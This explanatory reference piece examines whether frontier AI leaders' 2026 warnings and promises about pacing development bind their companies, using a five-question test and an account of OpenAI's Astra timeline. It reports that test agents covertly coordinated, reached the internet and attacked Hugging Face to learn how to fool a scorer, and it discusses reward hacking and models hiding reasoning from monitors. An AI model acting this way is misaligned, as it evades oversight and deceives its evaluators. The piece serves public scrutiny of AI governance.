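# AI company leaders' warnings about the pace of development, and how to judge whether they limit what the companies do

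## What there is to judge: the stages of building a model and what counts as a limit

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Meta. Since 2023, and much more often in 2026, the heads of several frontier labs have said publicly that AI is advancing too fast, while their companies have kept training and releasing stronger models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

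Whether a warning limits a company depends on what the company does at each stage of building and releasing a model. It can hold back when it plans a training run, during either of the two main stages of training, when its own staff start to use the model, when it gives selected partners access, or when it releases the model to everyone. A delay at one stage may not affect the others, so readers learn little from a company's claim that it is slowing down unless it says which stage it is delaying.

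### The stages at which a company can slow down

The first stage is planning, when the company decides how much computing power to use, collects and cleans the data, and sets a start date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can slow down at this stage by starting late or choosing a smaller run. Outsiders will rarely know how much it gave up, because labs guard their schedules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts news of a coming training run among the business information that a competitor could exploit. When a lab announces a postponement, outsiders have to rely on its word for the original date.

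Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives an enormous body of text and other data and learns to predict it. When its predictions are wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that other modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The title refers to perplexity, the usual measure of progress at this stage, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen.

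The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) described as learning by trial and error to maximize a reward. The reward may depend on people's judgments of the model's answers, or on an automatic check such as whether a piece of code works. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explained that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. They can also learn to collect the reward in ways the trainers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A lab that has stopped pretraining can still use reinforcement learning to make its existing model more capable, which is a significant loophole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after pretraining,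 and from using more computing power while a model works on an answer, rather than from larger models.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the public can use it. Many researchers apply the term only to models that nobody outside the company can access. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does tasks that shape the lab's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can buy access to it. The wider definition is better for judging slowdowns, since a model on public sale may also be writing the code for its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-4, which its staff had for six months before the public did, according to *Internal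 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and some models may never be released.

Releasing a model means making it available to customers or the public. A limited release is only for chosen partners, while a general release is open to anyone. Anthropic has done both with one model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

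In practice, the stages overlap and repeat. Developers go back and forth between training and testing, and staff may already be using an early version while later training continues.

### Why a late release need not slow research

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows that a company can limit a model's release without limiting its own research to the same degree. Anthropic was worried enough about the model's abilities to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, to make sure that it would not damage internal systems. It then opened an early version to staff on February 24, 2026. The system card, the document in which a lab describes a model and its test results, followed on April 7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of unofficial notes on the card. Even then, Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity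 work.

So for six weeks Anthropic's researchers had a tool that its customers did not. In March, in the middle of that period, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and because the comparison is with no AI at all, it does not show how much Mythos Preview added to the models that staff already had. But whatever the gain was, the people building the next model still had it while the release was delayed. Holding the model back kept a powerful hacking tool out of general circulation, which is a good reason for doing it, but it did not slow research.

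A lab's internal models can also stay ahead of the ones it sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on charts that Anthropic published in December 2026, identifies three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on the market. Anyone judging the pace of Anthropic's research by its product launches would have underestimated it.

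In the reverse case, a company pauses training without changing what customers can use now. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that every current Claude model was still on sale and unchanged. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued, and the company expected them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. If customers notice the delay at all, it will be when the next model arrives later than it might have.

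Six weeks in both cases, then, with close to opposite effects.

### Pause, pacing and the other terms

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as a training run. The activity has to be stated because the word is otherwise too broad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also announced the six-week postponement. These positions are consistent because he rejected a halt to the whole field but ordered one for a single training run.

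Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. It is unclear whether a paced lab should move slower than labs do today, or only slower than the much higher speed they expect once AI does most of the research. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, took the second view in a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. On Eth's reading, a lab could keep its promise to pace without ever going slower than it goes now. But Amodei also wrote that companies must slow the pace at which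 they improve their models, which gives people some grounds to expect an actual slowdown.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which can then do the same. The term can cover different degrees of automation. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that AI had not reached that point. Amodei later described a spectrum, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, AI writes routine code for filtering data, which labs have allowed for years. At the other end, each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. A promise to avoid recursive self-improvement therefore has to specify where on that spectrum it applies before anyone can tell whether a company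 has kept it.

One possible limit is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation, and Anthropic adopted 14 days on its own. A waiting period restricts internal deployment, which a delayed release does not, and it need not delay customers' access.

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. Under Anthropic's framework, a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold,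 but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Five questions for telling a limit from a worry

Anthropic explained in a footnote to the Mythos Preview card that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model from general release. The company's leaders chose to. The restraint was real, but nothing in the framework would have stopped them from reversing that decision. A governance limit is a stronger restraint, a rule that can stop or delay a model even when the people running the company want to go ahead.

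The five questions below are this reference's own way of telling such a limit from an expression of worry, not an official standard. They overlap with a test from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

1. Is there a stated trigger? A trigger is an event or a measurement that brings the promise into force. "If things become dangerous" is not one, because the speaker decides when things are dangerous. A precise trigger can still sit in the wrong place. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, including models that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reported. A rule that started at that amount of computing would have missed them.

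2. Is there a stated consequence? The promise should name what stops, at which stage, and what ends the stop. Amodei's proposal for legislation does part of this. It would block "the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, in the words quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The consequence is definite, and the thresholds are still to come.

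3. Can someone other than the chief executive apply it? That might be a board, a safety committee with its own authority, a regulator or a court. If only the chief executive can invoke the promise, it lasts as long as the chief executive's present opinion.

4. Can outsiders check it? Anyone can see a general release. Internal deployment is close to invisible, and a company's own reports go only so far. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with roughly the access of an employee.

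5. Does breaking it cost anything? The cost could be a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or a damaged reputation. A company that makes a promise alone can usually also withdraw it alone. In February 2026 Anthropic stepped away from an earlier commitment to pause development when safety lagged behind, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Where a company can rewrite the rule before it bites, reputation may be all that it stands to lose.

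The third question matters most because it follows directly from the definition of a governance limit. If only the chief executive can apply the consequence of a promise, the promise is a plan rather than a limit, even if its trigger and consequence are clear. Such a plan may be good, and it is more useful than an expression of worry because the public can at least notice a departure from it. The five questions do not measure sincerity, since a chief executive may worry deeply about a danger and still promise nothing. They also do not measure how much a rule restricts the company, since a rule could pass all five and delay a model by only a few hours.

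### The questions applied to an invented promise

Suppose the chief executive of an imaginary lab tells an interviewer, "If our next model turns out to be dangerously good at AI research, we will take the time we need before moving forward."

This statement expresses worry and attaches a condition, but it only partly defines the trigger. The speaker names a kind of ability but no test or score, so the lab can always decide that the model is good but not dangerously good. The consequence is also missing, since "moving forward" could refer to the next training run, internal deployment or release. The lab could postpone the public launch by three months, let its researchers use the model daily during that time, and claim to have kept its word. Only the chief executive has a say. Outsiders would see only a launch date, and breaking the promise would bring some bad press at most.

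Now suppose the lab instead publishes a rule that if a new model scores above 60 percent on a named test of AI research, no employee may use it for research on later models for 60 days. A board committee that the chief executive cannot dismiss starts and ends the period. An embedded evaluator reads the usage logs and publishes their contents. If the lab breaks the rule, it forfeits $500 million that an independent trustee already holds. All five answers are now yes, and the rule can bind a chief executive who has changed their mind.

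It still has loopholes. The lab could train its models in ways that keep the test score at 59. Its researchers can continue using the previous model, which may be nearly as good, and they can start pretraining the next one during the 60 days. Customers could have the new model on the first day.

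## Sorting what leaders have said by what it commits them to

The head of an AI company can express a fear, plead with Congress and make a firm promise within a few paragraphs of one essay, so it makes more sense to sort sentences than whole essays or people. For each sentence, a reader can ask who is supposed to act, whether the act is past or future, and what conditions are attached. Outsiders can check the claim "we have slowed down" but not "AI companies must slow down", even though the two look much alike in a headline.

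### Five kinds of statement

The examples in the table come from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), his two essays on pacing, and Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling or forecast | Amodei, June: AI is "advancing at a lightning pace" | Nothing the company does, though a forecast can turn out wrong |
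| Request to governments or rivals | Pachocki, September: safety commitments should become "widely mandated safety bars" | Opposing such a rule once a government proposes it |
| Conditional promise | Pachocki, September: OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" | Scaling up anyway, if anyone can show that the need had arisen |
| Unilateral commitment | Amodei, September: Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Keeping the evaluators out, or giving them much less access |
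| Report of something already done | Amodei, November: Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model | Evidence that it did not happen, or would have happened anyway |

A request commits a company to little until someone grants it. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the frontier labs to slow down together, but The Next Web noted that it stopped short of pausing on its own. An analysis from Fudan University described the pause in Anthropic's proposal as "conditional" and "collective". Labs in several countries would have to stop at the same time, with an effective way to verify that they had. Until then, the proposal did not require Anthropic to slow down. Requests are still worth recording, because a company that has publicly asked for a law will find it awkward to lobby against that law later.

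In *Our principles*, OpenAI wrote that it expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments" and others to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is a forecast, though it could be read as a promise to stop and wait. If no such period ever came, OpenAI would have predicted wrongly but would not have broken a commitment.

Other statements combine two kinds. Altman answered Amodei's September essay in a short post on X, which the blogger Manton Reece copied into his own post, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman's first sentence, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", is an opinion. He then praised the idea of independent evaluators with employee-like access and added that "we will do the same", which is a unilateral commitment with no date.

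Amodei's statement about the pretraining delay also mixes a report with a plan. When he published it on November 30, part of the delay from November to January was over and the rest was still planned. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprinted the passage on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Answering that takes evidence beyond the wording of the statement, because wording shows only what a company claims to have done.

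### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman told ABC News that people should be happy that "we are a little bit scared of this". He was expressing a feeling about a product that was already on sale, and he attached no plan to it.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar scale. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about almost everything else, including what to do, could sign it. It was a vague request that didn't make anyone in particular responsible for acting. A lab head could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself.

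Altman went further that month in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people. He wrote it with Greg Brockman, now the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They argued that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and that people around the world should democratically choose the bounds on those systems. But they admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Altman and Brockman left much the same question open in November 2026.

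### Amodei's September essay: a commitment to be watched

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He believed that a group of more capable agents with similarly bad aims could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, since similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

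Unlike most warnings, this one has a time limit, September 2027 at the latest. It will still be hard to judge whether it was right, because Amodei forecast what agents might be able to do. If no botnet appears, he can reasonably reply that the industry took precautions or that no agents tried.

His plan has three steps, which he said need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
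2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In September, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. The rest of its plan is a request. Evaluators make a company easier to check but do not slow it down, and every part of the plan that would directly limit speed depends on other companies or on governments. The line that sounds most like a promise to slow down is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Given the plan's three steps, "we" has to mean the industry as a whole.

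Amodei also had to explain why he wanted more time now when he had not wanted it earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even one or two extra years, if labs spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. (Alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the aims and values that people intend.)

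This argument is good for laboratory work but weaker for the other uses of a delay. Amodei himself added that more time would let the public deliberate about how society should use AI. That reason already applied in 2023. Legislators could have used a head start then, for example to draft a law on embedded evaluators, which they could have done without a misbehaving agent to study. Outside evaluators could also have begun negotiating for access.

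### Amodei's November essay: what he wants the law to require

By the end of November, the requests had become more precise. Amodei outlined possible US legislation based on five principles. Lifland (2026) went through them and quoted several at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

The first principle, risk assessment, would require companies to assess the dangers each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The third would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, which is now voluntary. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, set by the waiting period. The fifth, pacing the frontier, is the broadest. Johnson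 (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei considered two ways of doing this. The law could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block a model's training and deployment until its safeguards caught up. Amodei was open to both but more "enthusiastic" about blocking, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

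These rules would cover much more of a company's work than a rule about releases. Companies would have to assess risks at the start of training, long before customers see anything. Amodei also proposed letting the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could be given the power to decide when a pause is warranted. If Congress passed such a law, it would fully qualify as a governance limit, because an official could stop a model that Anthropic's leaders wanted to build.

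Amodei wanted a well-defined process for these decisions, so that officials could not make arbitrary or secretive ones. Lifland agreed that the government should have the power but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlighted two other positions Amodei took. Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. A company that only wanted weak national rules to replace strict state ones would probably not have asked for either.

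None of this binds Anthropic until a legislature acts. Amodei did list things the company was already doing, which he described as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the company was adopting its 14-day waiting period as an experiment. A company can end an experiment at any time without breaking its word.

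### "We would stop"

Amodei's strongest commitment is a conditional promise in the November essay. He gave three reasons for rejecting a general halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. After the third, he added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken literally, the clause is triggered only by a belief that AI cannot be built safely at all. A person who gave humanity a one in ten chance of getting through safely would still believe that safety was possible. Lifland, who disagrees with Amodei more than most, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and he wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Yet he does not think reducing the risk that far is impossible, so Amodei could adopt Lifland's whole view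 of the danger and the clause might still not apply.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggested a different condition for stopping. On his reading, Anthropic thinks all the labs should slow down, but it will not stop alone unless it thinks disaster is inevitable. He used invented odds to explain why. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by dropping out, even though continuing carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would continue if it put the chance of a good outcome at 50 percent for itself and 40 percent for its rivals. Its decision would depend on how it compares with its competitors, so the overall danger could become very large without causing it to stop.

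It is also unclear what evidence could produce the belief. Amodei's general view is that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who holds that view can take almost any accident as proof that the builders were careless, rather than that careful building is impossible. Amodei concluded from the Hugging Face incident that companies need more time and better practices, which fits this pattern. Mowshowitz argued that Amodei "has to take this position". Anthropic justifies being at the frontier by what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a leading company sets an example on safety and its rivals copy it. That strategy makes sense only if good practices can make AI safe enough, so Anthropic's leaders would have to give up the company's founding idea to activate the trigger.

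In the clause, Amodei identified the decision-maker only as "we" and did not name a board, a committee or an outside evaluator. He also did not specify whether training, internal use or sales would stop, or what would allow work to start again. Anthropic's own test for a credible pause requires three things, and the clause includes only one of them, a distant trigger.

When Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause, Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. If competition was a good enough reason to withdraw a formal policy, Amodei's ten-word aside in an essay is unlikely to constrain the company more. But the aside does give employees and journalists a sentence to quote back at him, which they wouldn't have if he had only expressed concern.

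### Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed"

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expresses the most worry of these texts. He wrote that internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he was concerned that no one was prepared for the consequences.

Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI reads these chains to check whether a model is planning something it should not. The method works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning, because then the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", and he gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages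 to people and other AIs, and trainers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

Pachocki considered the best argument for going fast anyway, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. Aligned AI could secure infrastructure, respond to rogue agents and invent new kinds of protection. He accepted the argument but warned against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness". He favored a combination of two approaches. Labs could steer automated research toward alignment and keep people involved, and they could coordinate to slow down until they trusted their safety measures.

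Pachocki's most quotable promise is that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training with more computing power. "Unilaterally" strengthens the promise because OpenAI could not use rivals' failure to agree as an excuse. But "as needed" removes most of that strength, because Pachocki did not say what would create the need or who would recognize it. In a companion post, which Fortune quoted, OpenAI assured readers that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI meant that AI does not make these decisions, but it did not say which people do.

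Near the end of the essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This comes close to a verdict on his own employer, but he followed it with "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", which is a forecast about labs in general, not a decision about his own. He was more definite about OpenAI's current work. The company steers its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and its first priority includes building an automated AI researcher. He added that greatly accelerating the field might not be the right collective choice. *An Alien Mind* therefore shows that OpenAI is pursuing the thing that worries its chief scientist, and that it will hold back at some point it has not specified.

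In a November essay that Altman called "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", Pachocki turned from what OpenAI would do alone to what the labs should do together. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the proposal. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would also agree on ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect. He was asking rivals to agree, though OpenAI had already taken one step by publishing its own perplexity scores to begin the discussion.

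### Altman and Brockman: limits without a number

A week later, and a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quoted in full in a piece of the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing the next capability threshold.

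Altman and Brockman want limits for a different reason than Amodei does. He mostly fears AI that has bad aims or is controlled by people who do, and hopes that careful work can fix both problems. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, progress on alignment alone would not justify removing the limits. Human abilities would also have to grow, and Altman and Brockman said the limits could loosen as that happened.

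In the sentence of their post that received the most attention, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future to get it. This is a preference between two outcomes, though they called it a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. OpenAI would have to act on it only if it concluded that its own way of building superintelligence surrendered control, and few companies would conclude that about themselves. In the same post, they wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

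*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists what the OpenAI post left out: where the first limit should be, when it would start, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen to a lab that did not. The post left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, roughly as Altman and Brockman had done in 2023. Downes, who writes about education and technology, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

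Constantin also reported that Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the beginning of a trigger, and Pachocki had already written in September that OpenAI's main monitoring method was becoming less reliable. If Altman and Brockman meant the threshold seriously, the obvious next step was to publish how much monitoring ability OpenAI had left and the minimum it needed. Without those figures, only OpenAI can judge how close it is to the first limit.

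Altman and Brockman did report one step OpenAI had already taken, a September pause in training and testing its most capable models. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on what one thinks of the rest of the post.

### How reports changed the meaning

When news reports shorten these texts, the stage of development is often the first detail they omit. In his November essay, Amodei described three separate restraints. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. It had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it kept testing, and it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

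Johnson accurately quoted the passage about the first two restraints, but he then wrongly connected the six-week delay to them. Readers of his article would think that Anthropic was holding one finished model back from the public and most of its staff until January. At least two models must have been involved, because the six-week delay concerned a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, and employees cannot use a model that does not exist yet.

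*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) opened with the company "pumping the brakes on the release" and explained in the next sentence that it had pushed back training. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also described a delayed release early on and correctly explained further down that the delay was to pretraining. A reader who saw only Nolan's headline, or stopped after two paragraphs of Landymore's article, would have been mistaken about which stage Anthropic had delayed. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) correctly described a paused general release, which Amodei had announced. Lotz was also right to report a delay in pretraining, but a reader who compared the two reports might assume that one was wrong.

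The word "slowdown" can mislead in a subtler way. Lotz fairly described the September essay as a call for "a slowdown in AI development", but the essay also ruled out a halt to training and predicted that progress would "still seem fast". Someone who saw only the word "slowdown" could easily expect Anthropic to stop training models, then accuse Amodei of hypocrisy when it released the next one. It would be more accurate to criticize him for asking the industry to slow down without saying how much Anthropic would.

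Landymore's headline has a similar fault. The passages he quoted from Altman are about how capable AI should become relative to people, and none of them is a complaint about speed. A lab could accept the kind of limit on capability that Altman and Brockman proposed and still approach it as fast as its chips allowed.

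## Checking OpenAI's words against its decisions on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed the development of its newest models, including one called Astra, so that its safeguards could catch up. This claim is easier to check than most because OpenAI published a dated post at nearly every step, and journalists and outside researchers investigated what happened during the same weeks.

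The highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hard target given only a general goal.

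| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Condition for going ahead | Evidence OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20: OpenAI connects its own agents to an attack on Hugging Face | The test that led to the attack, and research runs in which frontier models could run code or get online | Customer products | A security review of each kind of work | An incident report on August 26 |
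| Late July to early August: first training pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Other research and product work | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | A description of the new controls on August 18, without test results |
| August 7: OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them | Meeting the controls | A list of the controls |
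| August 18: OpenAI announces the slowdown | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads, all still on hold | Smaller training runs and tests | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Some tests of monitoring on August 26 |
| August 28: the largest run restarts | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run | New safety and security requirements | A statement on September 1 that the requirements were in place |
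| September 1: OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient, and releases it within days | Most users' access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | General release | Wider access for defenders after a trial with a small group | Results of several tests of Astra |
| September 20 to 25: an agent gets online again, and OpenAI pauses a second time | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Closing the gap and attacking the repaired system to test it | An account on October 23 |
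| October 1: training resumes | The model that got online, whose training OpenAI abandoned | Training of its other top models | As above | The same account, 22 days after the restart |
| November: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing that OpenAI announced | Training and release | None announced | Alignment test results |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each working on one task in an isolated computer environment, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and agents stuck on these tasks caused most of the trouble. They found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging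 Face to try to cheat on the test. Most of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack.

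On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents went to Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. METR admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough to restart training.

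OpenAI had already made one bad decision to restart testing. A team inside the company saw agents using a message board and getting online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. The security team closed a known hole, rebuilt the affected software and let the tests resume. By July 8, agents were online again. Axios highlighted the missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI conceded that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

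### How long the first pause lasted

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the slowdown on August 18, though some reports place the post in September, perhaps because the second pause came then. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI "would pause" some training. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of that two-week pause to late July, so it must have ended by the middle of August, before the ABC report appeared.

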